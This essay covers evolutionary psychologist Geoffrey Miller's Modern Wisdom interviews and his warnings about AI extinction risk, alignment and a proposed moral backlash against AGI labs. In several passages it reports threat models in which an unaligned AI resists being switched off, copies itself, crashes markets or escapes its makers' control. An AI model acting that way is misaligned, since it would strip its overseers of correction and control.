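# Geoffrey Miller's Modern Wisdom interviews and his warnings about AI risk

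## Who is Geoffrey Miller, and how did existential risk enter his Modern Wisdom interviews?

Geoffrey Miller (born 1965) is an American evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, best known for books on sexual selection, courtship and consumer behavior. Since at least 2017 he has also warned publicly that artificial intelligence could end humanity. He has discussed both interests on Modern Wisdom, the interview podcast that Chris Williamson has hosted since 2018. Williamson is a British nightclub promoter and former contestant on the reality show *Love Island*. In The Browser's *Chris Williamson on how Love Island cured his existential crisis*, he describes the podcast as a way of learning in public, in which he picks something he is trying to work out that week and invites a guest who may have an answer.

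Miller has been on the show at least twice:

- 7 February 2022, episode 432: Modern Wisdom's *An Evolutionary Psychologist's Dating Advice* (2022), an hour and 41 minutes, mostly on dating and marriage.
- 6 July 2023, episode 650: Williamson's *How Dangerous Is The Threat Of AI To Humanity?*, wholly on AI.

Miller's two appearances were seventeen months apart, so he is not a frequent guest. There could be a third, because the list of interviews he keeps online ends in 2019, before either of these.

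### From neural networks to mate choice

Miller's early work was close to AI. As a graduate student in cognitive psychology at Stanford in the late 1980s, he learned about neural networks from David Rumelhart, a leading researcher in the field, and in 1989 he and two colleagues published a paper on designing them by simulated evolution. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections, but someone must first decide which units to connect. Miller and his colleagues used a genetic algorithm to make that choice. The algorithm writes each candidate wiring plan as a string of digits, builds the network, trains it and scores its performance. It then splices together the strings of the best-scoring plans, adds random mutations and repeats the cycle. According to Miller's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2025), the paper had 1,299 citations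 by December 2024, more than anything else he has written except the book *The Mating Mind*.

From 1992 to 1994 Miller was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Sussex, in a group that evolved neural networks to control robots. Some of his work there, with Dave Cliff, simulated pursuit and evasion, with one population evolving to chase and another evolving to flee. Every improvement on one side changes the problem for the other, which makes it hard to tell whether either side is getting better in any absolute sense. Cliff and Miller published a paper in 1995 on how to measure such progress.

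Miller has given two accounts of leaving. On the podcast Manifold, Miller describes being drawn to evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a set of adaptations that natural and sexual selection produced. Miller's adviser at Stanford had hired Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who were then founding the field, and Miller spent time with them and was hooked. In the interview in Shapira's *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, from July 2025, Miller also gives a moral motive. Miller recalls that working on agents that would make decisions and act in the real world "started to freak me out", and recalls wondering, around the birth of a first child in 1996, whether it was an ethical career.

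The worry may well have been real, but it can only be part of the explanation. Miller's doctoral dissertation, written before the child was born, was already about sexual selection and the evolution of the human brain. The account of a moral motive also relies on a memory almost thirty years old, told on a show about AI doom.

The new field was a poor career choice, and Miller spent about nine years in temporary posts before the University of New Mexico hired him in 2001. He received tenure in 2008. *The Mating Mind* (2000) made his name by arguing that art, humor, language and even kindness evolved partly because they attracted mates. *Mate* (2015), written with Tucker Max, turned the research into dating advice for men. Most of this work draws on signaling theory, the idea that much of what people do advertises their underlying traits to others. Miller had stopped doing technical work on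 AI by the late 1990s, well before the methods behind today's systems took off.

### Effective altruism and existential risk

Miller returned to AI through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its followers compare causes by how much is at stake, how much other people already do, and how far extra money or effort would go. Many started with malaria, which kills large numbers of people and is cheap to prevent, or with the suffering of farmed animals.

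The same way of comparing causes led many of them to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. About 130 million people are born each year. If humanity lasted another million years at that rate, 130 trillion more people would be born. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth, on average, 130 million lives, more than any malaria program could save.

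Some philosophers hold that failing to bring a person into existence wrongs nobody, which removes most of the 130 trillion from the calculation. Other critics doubt that anyone can tell an action that shifts the odds by one in a million from one that does nothing. Even if both objections are right, a large danger over the next few decades would threaten people who are already alive, so existential risk would matter without counting the unborn.

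Miller came to effective altruism (EA) through animal welfare. In a 2018 interview with the blog Putanumonit, Miller credits the introduction to both to Diana Fleischman, a long-time vegan who was then Miller's girlfriend. Miller gave up chicken and small farmed fish and began donating $1,000 a year to a charity that promotes veganism, reasoning that the money would convert a dozen people. Many of the people Miller then met in the movement cared most about AI, and Miller told Shapira that this revived an old interest in the subject.

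The dates in Miller's CV fit that story. In August 2016 he spoke on virtue signaling at an EA conference in Berkeley. That November he gave a talk in Sydney on the existential risk of sending messages to extraterrestrials. In October 2017 he spoke on evolutionary psychology and existential risk from AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was one of the first organizations to work on advanced AI safety.

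Miller also began to teach the subject. He taught a seminar called "The Psychology of Effective Altruism" at the University of New Mexico in the spring of 2018, 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2025, with 20, 25, 16, 9 and 8 students respectively. Some of his human sexuality classes had more students in a single term than the seminar's total of 78.

Miller's credentials on AI risk need some qualification. He has built learning systems, but long ago, and has long training in how human minds and motives work. His CV lists catastrophic risk and AI safety first among his research interests, but none of his roughly sixty journal papers is on AI safety. He has written about it mostly on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online discussion board, where he had published 39 posts and 705 comments on all subjects by August 2025.

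### What Miller thought in 2018

Miller visited MIRI about six months before the Putanumonit interview and came away unconvinced. In the interview, he criticized the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. An agent with one chooses the action *a* with the highest expected score, the sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P is the probability of the outcome and U its score. Miller thought MIRI's researchers still hoped that the right utility function would ensure the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can.

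Miller objected that human motivation does not work this way and would not have evolved to. He also could not imagine how anyone would put a master utility function into a truly general AI, or protect it afterwards against "mutation, drift, learning, and damage".

The point about humans is weaker, because engineers might still be able to build a machine with a master utility function even if people lack one. The worry about drift is more fundamental, because it applies to whatever values developers manage to instill, by whatever method. It is also more relevant to current AI. Companies now train language models on text and human feedback instead of writing out a utility function for them, but they still have to keep a model's behavior stable as it learns and changes.

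The interviewer asked what would work if research of MIRI's kind would not, and Miller suggested force, or something close to it. In a draft paper on messages to aliens, he had suggested that the United Nations keep an equivalent of SEAL Team Six, the American commando unit, to stop anyone who sent them. Part of him thought that if a group came close to AGI, somebody should likewise shut it down "with extreme prejudice". His more sober proposal was a set of institutions like those that deal with nuclear proliferation. He had no faith in informal norms such as the Asilomar principles, a voluntary code that AI researchers had drawn up in 2017, and pictured a Chinese group nearing AGI in fifteen years with no reason to care about them. This position is odd for someone who would later put so much hope in moral stigma, which is also an informal norm.

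Miller said at the time that effective altruism appealed to "a tiny fraction of one percent of the population" and should stay small and elite while it worked out its principles.

### The 2022 episode

Four years later, Miller discussed existential risk on a popular podcast, though it was not the main topic. In his description of Modern Wisdom's episode 432, Williamson presents Miller as the researcher whose work underlies much of the dating advice in the "manosphere", a loose set of online communities that advise men on women and masculinity. Williamson wanted to know how much of that advice was accurate and how much distorted the research. The listed topics include how evolutionary psychology can make marriages happier, the game theory of slut-shaming, and how women can "hack" hypergamy, the tendency to prefer partners of higher status. The last topic listed is why Williamson and Miller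 "are going to dedicate our lives to existential risk".

The talk at MIRI was more than four years old, so this was not a conversion for Miller. It may have been closer to one for Williamson, who had told The Browser in 2021 that working in the service of others would resolve most people's existential crises, and that his years of filling nightclubs had never felt like that kind of work. Taken literally, the phrase overstates what followed, at least for Miller. He kept giving conference talks about polyamory and sexual kinks, and in the spring of 2025 he taught 66 students about human sexuality and eight about effective altruism.

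Only fragments of what the two men said about existential risk are in print. The website PodcastMentions automatically lists the books mentioned in the Modern Wisdom episode *An Evolutionary Psychologist's Dating Advice*, with a quoted line for each. One line is "Like everybody watching this should go read Toby Ord's The Precipice." The next is a recommendation for Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*, on the risk of nuclear war. These two books come last on the list, and the rest of it seems to follow the order of the conversation, so existential risk probably came up near the end.

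It is unclear whether Miller or the host made the two recommendations. The software attributes both to "the host", but it also credits the host with writing *Spent*, which is Miller's book, and misspells Miller's first name as "Jeffrey". The wording could suit either a seasoned advocate giving out a reading list or an enthusiastic host. No published transcript shows who made them, so it is safest to say that one of the two did and the other may have agreed.

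Of the two books, *The Precipice* (2020) matters more here because it ranks AI as the greatest risk. Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, argues that humanity entered a new period in 1945, when it gained the power to destroy itself but not the wisdom to handle that power. He thinks this period cannot last long, because either people will reduce the risks and keep them low, or a catastrophe will destroy humanity. The book gives rough odds of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

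| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, including some not shown | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimate for nuclear war looks surprisingly low for a book that a listener was meant to read beside Ellsberg's because he counts only existential catastrophes. A full nuclear exchange could kill billions of people, but Ord thinks some survivors would probably remain and could rebuild, so it would not be existential. He sees AI as different because humans owe their control of the planet to their intelligence. Many AI researchers expect machines to overtake people this century, and nobody yet knows how to make such machines reliably pursue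 what people value. A system with other goals would have reason to resist being switched off, and humanity might never recover from losing to it.

These estimates are Ord's careful judgments, not measurements, and he warns that any of them could be too high or too low by a factor of three. AI would stay at or near the top of the table even after errors of that size, and a listener who took the advice in 2022 would have come away seeing AI as the main threat, whether or not Miller and Williamson had discussed it on air.

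Miller's thinking had moved the same way by the end of that year. Manifold recorded its interview with him within weeks of the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors. As in the dating episode, the subject came last. In the chapter list for Manifold's *Geoffrey Miller*, AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value, begins after an hour and a half. But Miller now called AI a crucial issue and doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. He said that parents can barely align with their own children, and asked which religion an AI should follow when most people are religious but their faiths disagree. He suggested slowing AI research down and waiting "just a few centuries". About seven months later, Miller returned to Modern Wisdom for an episode entirely about AI.

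## What did Miller say about the danger of AI?

Episode 650 of Williamson's podcast runs for about 80 minutes. In the description, Williamson promises to cover the key risks from AI, the three biggest existential risks and how AI will affect people's lives. He also asks whether large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could become conscious simply by growing more powerful, and whether making AGI would be like creating a god or a demon. There seems to be no published transcript, so the best guide to Miller's answers is what he said and wrote elsewhere.

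The interview closest in time to the Modern Wisdom episode, released on 6 July 2023, is Greenberg's *Is evolutionary psychology just a bunch of "just so" stories?* (2023), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. It came out that September, but Miller mentions in it that OpenAI had announced a large new commitment to alignment research within the past 24 hours. OpenAI made that announcement on 5 July, so he probably spoke to Greenberg within a day or so of the Modern Wisdom release.

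The three existential risks were probably AI, pandemics and nuclear war. About five weeks before the episode, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the other two, and Miller told Shapira in 2025 that he had signed it as well. He treats the three differently. In a later comment on the online forum LessWrong, Miller points out that tens of thousands of people in dozens of government agencies work on preventing nuclear war, while AI safety has almost nobody in positions of power. This shows that AI risk is neglected but not how large it is. Miller thinks it is large, and gave Shapira a 50% chance of doom, which could fall to 5% this century if people were sensible or rise to 80% if they were "really stupid". He offered no calculation behind these guesses.

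Speaking to Shapira in 2025, Miller allowed for both godlike and demonic AI. His best realistic outcome comes from the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent machines run a galactic civilization and trillions of happy humans live more or less as their pets. In his worst outcome, a superintelligence exterminates humanity and then sends self-copying probes across the galaxy, ruining things for any other civilization. He thinks rushing to build a superintelligence makes the Culture outcome very unlikely.

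Miller's answer on consciousness is harder to guess. He told Greenberg how hard it is to control "other intelligent sentient beings", whether toddlers or AGIs. Taken literally, this implies that an AGI would be conscious, but it was a passing comparison, and it leaves open whether more power would be enough to make an AI conscious. If consciousness depends on processing information in a particular way, a model could become far better at predicting text without getting any closer to being conscious. Asking the model would not help much, because it has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings. Miller's warning about extinction does not depend on the answer, because a machine can pursue a harmful goal whether or not it feels anything.

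### Why human-level AI might be enough

Miller told Greenberg that AGI means AI about as capable as "a pretty smart human" across most human domains. The usual definition is slightly stricter and requires AI to match people at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human in almost every field.

Miller thinks that an unaligned AGI could be dangerous without becoming an ASI, because of its speed. He compares it to a fighter who is no stronger than the opponent but moves 1,000 times faster. An AGI that fast would do nearly three years of human work in a day. If it were as good as a hedge fund trader, it could make itself rich or crash the stock market without a robot body. Greenberg added that it could also copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, one would become more than four billion in 32 days, provided there were enough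 computers to run them. Williamson also says in his description that AI can process information thousands of times faster than people, so the argument about speed probably came up on Modern Wisdom too.

Faster thinking speeds up a task only when thinking is the slow part, and Miller makes this point himself when he argues against the promised benefits of AI. He told Shapira that an ASI would not quickly conquer aging, because clinical trials are slow no matter how fast the researcher thinks. The same kind of delay would slow an AI that needed laboratories, factories or large numbers of cooperative people. Miller could reply that markets and propaganda already move at digital speed, and that wrecking things is easier than building them. That is a good reason to expect serious disruption, but a disruption such as a market crash would not be enough to cause extinction.

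### Whose values?

Miller's most distinctive argument is about what an AI should be aligned with. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), posted ten months before the episode, he complains that researchers tend to picture either a single user or all of humanity, though most systems would serve groups whose members disagree. A household robot might have to please two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. An AI advising an army platoon would serve a lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers with different ambitions and attitudes to risk, while thousands of civilians nearby might have no say.

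Some researchers hoped to solve the problem with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what a person wants by interacting with them. Miller doubts that this could cope with many people who form shifting alliances. The number of possible coalitions does grow quickly with group size, from 31 for the family of five to about 35 trillion for a platoon of 45 (2ⁿ − 1 for *n* people, counting single members). But good butlers and sergeants handle such groups every day without considering every coalition, and a capable AI might do the same.

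Aligning AI with religious values is harder. Miller told Greenberg that 80% of people are involved in organized religion, while about 80 or 90% of AI researchers are atheists, often with contempt for religious values. He does not think a vaguely spiritual AI would satisfy anyone. He expects Muslims to want systems fully aligned with Islam, and evangelical Christians to want the same for the teachings of Jesus.

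Suppose an AI orders the food for a hospital with Muslim and Sikh patients. Many Muslims eat only halal meat, which comes from animals slaughtered by an Islamic method. The Sikh code of conduct forbids initiated Sikhs to eat such meat. Any single meat dish would therefore break somebody's rule, but the AI can easily order two dishes, or a vegetarian one, because each rule covers only what its own followers eat.

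Other choices have to be the same for everybody. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Muslims, Jews and Christians, and asks an AI to pick one day a week on which all public offices will close. The three groups might rank the days like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
| Jews | Saturday | Sunday | Friday |
| Christians | Sunday | Friday | Saturday |

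Two of the three groups prefer Friday to Saturday, two prefer Saturday to Sunday, and two prefer Sunday to Friday. Whichever day the AI picks, two thirds of the city would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It supports Miller's argument better than the stories about families and platoons do, because it shows that even if an AI knew exactly what every person wanted, there might be no fact about what the group wanted.

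Mixed cities still settle on days off by voting, taking turns or letting people swap shifts, and most residents put up with a result they would not have chosen. Compromise fails only with people who cannot accept it, such as a believer who thinks God requires everyone to obey the same law.

Conflicting values therefore rule out an AI that fully satisfies everyone. Miller sometimes sets the standard for alignment about that high, though no government or marriage has ever met it. When a commenter wrote that solving AI safety would mean ending conflict between all beings, Miller replied that this was exactly the worry, because living things that compete for limited resources will always have clashing interests.

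Readers of the essay proposed lower standards. One wanted an AI that made only the improvements nearly everyone would welcome, such as saving someone dying of cancer. Miller answered that billions of people consider death natural and good, and might think an AI that invented regenerative medicine was evil. He is probably wrong about most of them, since people who call death natural still take their sick children to the hospital. Another reader would settle for an AI that obeyed the relevant human authority within the limits of human rights law. Such an AI would rule out the worst outcomes, including extinction, though it would not embody anyone's ideal values.

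In the discussion under *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Miller conceded that people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. He also liked the idea of an AI that learned shared values from constitutions and laws. This concession matters because an AI that reliably refused to murder anyone would already remove most of the danger of extinction.

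### Who gives the orders?

Much technical alignment research tries to find out what goes on inside an AI system and to get the system to do what people tell it. This work does not involve choosing values, and it would look much the same if every researcher were devout. A commenter called Slider made a similar point under the essay, comparing Miller's question to arguing about where a rocket should go before anyone knows whether it will explode on the launch pad. Miller replied that the destination matters a lot if most of humanity would enjoy watching the rockets rain fire on its enemies.

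Miller's argument about misuse is better than the one about impossibility. Even if engineers learn to build a superintelligence that obeys its user, he worries that the user might be a religious extremist, an antinatalist (someone who believes it is wrong to bring new people into existence), or an environmentalist who thinks the Earth would be better off without humans. He told Shapira that tens of millions of people hold this last view and want humanity wiped out. He cited no survey, and the number seems far too high for people who would actually do it, but one such person with a sufficiently powerful AI would be enough.

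Miller also doesn't trust well-meaning developers to keep control of AI. He told Greenberg that everyone thinks their own values are the right ones, and that anyone can give in to money, pressure or blackmail. In his view, once an AI system can earn trillions of dollars or sway billions of people, governments and terrorists will target whoever controls it, and AI researchers have no training in resisting them.

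Shapira expects things to go wrong earlier. He thinks the first superintelligence will escape its makers' control and pursue its own goals, so it will hardly matter whose values they tried to give it. Better ways to control AI would make this less likely, but they would also make AI more useful to the people Miller fears.

### Impossible, or only very hard?

Researchers often divide alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that goal rather than another that produces the same behavior in training. For example, a robot trained to pick apples in an orchard where all the apples are red may instead learn to pick red things.

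In September 2022, Miller called himself a relative newcomer to AI safety and thought there was at least a 70% chance that others had already discussed his question exhaustively. In July 2023, he told Greenberg that alignment might be "basically impossible". Two years later, he told Shapira he had a hunch, which he could not prove, that inner and outer alignment were both "unsolvable in principle, ever". Shapira disagreed and thinks both are solvable, but probably not within the next couple of decades.

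Miller doubts outer alignment because groups disagree with each other and because, he thinks, individuals don't have a coherent set of values either. He worried that developers in the San Francisco Bay Area might try to teach an ASI their own liberal values without fully understanding why they hold them. The ASI would then resolve the contradictions in those values and arrive at a consistent goal that happened to end humanity. Miller admitted that this concern was vague. The scenario also depends on the ASI acting on its revised values without checking with anyone, which is a failure of control as much as a problem with the values.

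He also draws an analogy with evolution, which took tens or hundreds of millions of years to produce animals whose nervous systems reliably help their genes survive and reproduce. Even now, people often pursue goals that leave them with no children. Miller sees no reason why aligning an ASI should take only a few years.

The analogy shows that a long selection process can produce a system whose goals differ from what was selected for. It is much less useful for estimating how long alignment will take. Evolution also needed hundreds of millions of years to produce human intelligence, and Miller is worried because engineers might do the same within decades. If they can produce intelligence that much faster than evolution did, they might also solve alignment faster, because they can inspect, test and retrain a system, while evolution had no such foresight.

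Miller does not consistently claim that alignment is impossible. In the same interview he said that it might take ten years, a hundred or ten thousand, and that he would trust the judgment of distant descendants who thought they had solved it. His warning depends only on the weaker and much more believable claim that somebody may build an ASI before anyone knows how to align it. Developers can already train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests most of the time, so inner alignment is not completely out of reach. But good behavior on work that people can check is limited evidence of how a system much more capable than those people would behave.

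### Harm short of extinction

Miller also predicts that AI will do great damage even if it kills nobody. In Keller's *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, an interview from before the 2024 US election, he said he expects mass unemployment to cause a mass loss of self-esteem, meaning and even sexual attraction within relationships. He thinks this could be the most disruptive thing society has ever faced. He said people might adopt "the mindset of a medieval serf", no longer taking pride in their intelligence and creativity and valuing themselves only for physical jobs that robots still do badly.

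Miller defined AGI to Shapira as AI that can learn any task at a cost competitive with human labor, and mass unemployment follows almost directly from that definition. The loss of meaning is less certain, since plenty of retired people live happily without a job. Miller accepts that some people would be content with video games and a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, but he expects ambitious people to become activists or rebels. He also told Shapira that families who earn their own living have a kind of freedom, which they would lose if they depended on the state or an ASI for food and housing, because whoever was paying might eventually ask why so many people were needed.

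One of Miller's more specific predictions is that AI could collapse the art market. He told Keller that his daughter, who paints and sculpts for a living, and her friends from art school are terrified of AI. Rich people buy paintings partly as investments, so they may stop buying if they cannot tell what human art will be worth in ten years. Keller replied that people value art partly because another mortal human made it. Miller's own work on signaling seems to support Keller. If a painting impresses people because it took rare skill and years of practice, an abundance of AI-generated images need not make it worthless and might even make it more desirable.

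Miller chooses which harms to discuss based on his audience. In comments on LessWrong, he says he talks to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, which he thinks ASI would undermine through unemployment and artificial sexual partners. With liberals, he would talk about the gap between AI trillionaires and everyone else. He may well believe all of it, but how much he emphasizes a harm in any one talk is a poor guide to how likely he thinks it is.

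Miller's prediction with the clearest deadline was about propaganda. He told Keller that AI would become the most powerful propaganda tool ever made, and that the AI industry would use it to drown out criticism, probably starting within five or ten years. He thought the public had only until then to debate AI honestly. His prediction assumes that the companies will act together, although they are rivals, and that their critics won't have similar tools.

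## How would moral stigma slow AGI development, and would it work?

Because of these dangers, Miller wants to stop work on AGI and ASI for decades at least, and he thinks the quickest way to do that is to make the work shameful.

### The case for waiting

"What is the hurry?" Miller asked Shapira in 2025. He thinks life is good for most people and the other existential risks are manageable, so he sees no need to gamble on a superintelligence that might fix everything. He would be happy with another 10,000 or 100,000 years of progress using only narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as finding a route or helping with medical research.

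Shapira gave the usual reply, that delaying AGI by a couple of decades would leave billions of people to suffer and die of things it might have cured. Miller doesn't believe AGI would deliver those cures. He says that if people want longer lives, they should spend the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that now go into AI on longevity research instead.

Delaying AGI could be worthwhile even if it would end death. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If a safe AGI would end all death on its first day, each year of delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. A year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Miller thinks sensible behavior could cut the risk from 50% to 5%, and that 45-point reduction would justify a delay of up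 to 60 years. It would not justify the few centuries he has also suggested, unless one counts people not yet born or shares his doubts that AGI would end death.

Miller went further and denied that AI had done more good than harm so far. When Shapira pointed out that OpenAI was earning $14 billion a year, Miller said people were paying for "an exciting new toy" and that he didn't subscribe to any chatbot himself. Dismissing AI as a toy was hard to defend even in 2025, when many customers were already using it for their jobs. But his case against AGI doesn't depend on that, because a useful chatbot is no evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

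### Would China build it anyway?

In 2018 Miller imagined a Chinese group nearing AGI with no reason to care about Western norms. By 2025 he was much more hopeful. He told Shapira that China's leaders are on average smarter than America's and take a longer view, and that they would not rush to build an ASI if they knew nobody could control it. He believes that building ASI would be a loss for everyone, including whoever built it first.

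The argument depends on what each country thinks it would win. The table gives made-up scores for the United States and China, in that order, and higher scores are better.

| What happens | If the builder can control ASI | If nobody can control ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds it | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States builds it | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Only China builds it | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Both build it | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

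If the builder can control ASI, each country does better by building it, whatever the other does. Both therefore build it and score 2, though each would score 3 if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and many people in Washington see the race this way. If nobody can control ASI, building it never helps anyone, and Miller concludes that neither side would be tempted to cheat on a ban.

But governments won't be certain either way. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that the builder could control ASI, which is about what Miller's estimate of doom implies. If China stops, the United States gets 3 by stopping too and an average of 2 by building. If China builds, the United States gets an average of 1 by building and 0.5 by stopping. Each country would stop if it trusted the other to stop, and race if it didn't. Fear of ASI therefore makes a treaty possible, but each country would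 still need a way to check that the other had stopped.

### How a backlash would work

Miller posted his essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* on the EA Forum on 31 May 2023, five weeks before his second Modern Wisdom episode. He wrote it for a contest in which Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds many EA projects, asked how likely AGI was by January 2043. Miller complained that forecasters usually focus on how hard AGI is to build and assume that money and talent will remain available. He thought public anger could cut off both.

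Miller probably had the idea in mind when he recorded the episode, but it is unknown whether he raised it there. Williamson's description of the episode doesn't mention stigma or any plan for slowing AI. In the essay, Miller had predicted a backlash without saying whether it would be good, and he told a reader on LessWrong that he would probably recommend it in later essays. If listeners did hear about the idea in July 2023, they may have heard a forecast rather than a call to action.

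Miller thinks two centuries of science fiction, starting with *Frankenstein*, have already prepared the public to fear AI, and that it will only take something in the news to set the fear off. He expects unemployment to do this within five to 20 years, probably starting with lawyers, accountants, journalists and other professionals. They are educated and politically active, and without jobs they would have plenty of time to organize. He also expects disgust at sexual uses of AI, such as fake pornography of real people and robots with children's bodies, and horror at killings by hacked cars or drones.

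The public doesn't need to understand how AI works for a backlash to happen. Miller writes that its likelihood has little to do with whether AGI is possible or whether anyone can align it. Moral disgust is contagious, so people who find one use of AI revolting may come to feel the same way about the researchers, their employers and anyone who does business with them.

From there he follows the disgust to the things an AI company needs:

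- **Researchers.** Friends and family would shun them and nobody would want to date them. Most could move to well-paid work in cybersecurity or gaming, so he expects many to leave.
- **Money.** Funds that screen out tobacco or weapons would screen out AI too. If a large company such as Microsoft owned part of a hated AI laboratory, its share price would fall until it sold the laboratory or shut it down.
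- **Suppliers.** Banks, law firms, cloud providers and even caterers would refuse the business to protect their own names.
- **Legal permission.** Revulsion at gas attacks in the First World War made it easier to ban chemical weapons. Miller thinks a worldwide stigma would do the same for an AGI treaty, and that ordinary people would help to enforce it by reporting anyone who broke it.

These effects would be strongest together. A researcher might put up with rude neighbors for a large salary, but not if investors had also stopped funding that salary. The backlash could also fail to start, because each investor or supplier who refuses to work with AI companies leaves more business for those who stay. The essay has no estimate of how many people would have to join before the rest followed. Miller says only that a backlash strong enough to slow AGI by 2043 is fairly likely.

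Miller rules out violence, mostly for tactical reasons. Activists who hurt people lose their claim to be morally better than their opponents. In the comments he said that the movement would need enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, but not so much that anyone attacked researchers. One reader, who also opposed violence, doubted that anybody could control public anger so precisely. The reader seems right, because a campaign that condemns violence still can't control everyone who believes its message, and Miller wants the public to see these researchers roughly as it sees mass murderers.

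### The stigma Miller knows best

When asked for a technology that stigma had slowed, Miller named research fields close to his own: behavior genetics (the study of how genes affect behavior), intelligence research, evolutionary psychology and the study of sex differences. He says left-wing activists scared students away from these fields, cut off government funding and kept the work out of leading journals. He wants to use the same methods against AI.

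Miller has some first-hand knowledge of stigma. He told Shapira that evolutionary psychologists have very few jobs to apply for anywhere in the world because their field is so stigmatized. But he is an interested party, and weak results and competition for posts can also keep a field small.

Even if Miller is right about the cause, the comparison supports his case less than he thinks. Those fields depended on universities and public grants, so a hostile committee could do a lot of damage, while the leading AI companies have customers and private investors. Behavior genetics also recovered once reading DNA became cheap. Its researchers now run studies with more than a million participants, and companies sell genetic screening of embryos to the public. The stigma never went away, but it mattered less once the work became cheap and useful, and AI is quickly becoming both.

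Miller also thinks the activists were wrong. He told a LessWrong reader that these fields had offered society huge benefits until political attacks crushed them. So by his own account, the stigma in his best example of effective stigma suppressed good science. That supports his claim that a backlash need not be accurate to work, but it should also worry anyone who wants to start one, since theirs could suppress good science too.

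### What his readers objected to

Several readers thought AI would be too useful to stop. One pointed to pornography, which makes a great deal of money even though many people disapprove of it. Miller replied that a few people with cameras can make pornography for a few thousand dollars, while an AI company needs far more capital, skilled staff and rented computers, so it is vulnerable in many more ways. Another reader brought up cybercrime, which needs skilled people and carries more stigma than pornography but still flourishes where governments tolerate it.

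Miller's point about capital is a good one, since only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. However, companies with that much money can also pay people to put up with disapproval. Miller himself has complained that AI companies pay researchers enough to ignore their ethical qualms. He also replied that the benefits of AGI are speculative and that a public which had come to see AI as evil would stop believing in them anyway. That reply might work against promises about the future, but it is less likely to persuade people who already save hours of work by using AI.

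Another reader worried that the anger would be directed at the wrong technology. Most of Miller's triggers involve misuse of narrow AI, but the main extinction risk comes from AGI. A government could ban sex robots and killer drones, satisfy most of the public, and leave the AGI laboratories alone. Miller admitted he was very unsure whether a backlash could slow AI, though he thought a few million influential and committed people would be enough.

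In later comments, Miller says that only people trying to build AGI or ASI deserve the stigma, and that he has no problem with self-driving cars or matchmaking apps. (He is chief science advisor to Keeper, which makes an AI matchmaking app.) The distinction is sensible, but it fits badly with his essay, where he argues that stigma is powerful because disgust spreads to everything nearby, even an AI lab's caterers. That disgust can probably spread to AI matchmaking apps too.

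Miller and a LessWrong commenter disagreed about whether to condemn AGI researchers or only their work. The commenter would call AGI research evil, but not every researcher, and cited a Talmud story in which a rabbi's wife tells him to pray for an end to sins, not sinners. The commenter argued that calling people evil ends the conversation and makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Miller answered that ten years of polite conversation had failed and that people naturally judge other people, not abstract forces. He would let researchers redeem themselves if they quit, exposed what their employers were doing and joined the campaign.

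An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the stigma's intended targets, joined the same discussion and doubted that the tactic would work. He said that other commenters' comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to people who held such views. One man's reaction doesn't settle the matter, and Miller could reply that current staff matter less than the students who might replace them. But his plan needs insiders to defect, and they are more likely to do so if they expect to be welcomed.

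The commenter's approach seems better to me on balance because it keeps the pressure on the work while making it easier for people to leave.

### The National Conservatism Conference

In early September 2025, Miller presented the proposal at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington to about 1,200 people, including Trump administration staff. He published the full text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He told the audience that ASI would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion, and put his estimate of doom at "well over 50%", up from the 50% he had given Shapira that summer. He called for strict regulations, treaties and a global campaign to ostracize anyone trying to build ASI, whom he wanted people to treat as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

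Later that day Miller confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, from the audience. He told Sankar that the AI industry shares virtually no ideology with national conservatism, according to a news report excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*. Senator Josh Hawley also criticized AI there, warning in a speech published by his office as *ICYMI* (2025) that it threatens the common man. Miller therefore did not create the American right's hostility to AI, though he expressed it in harsher moral terms.

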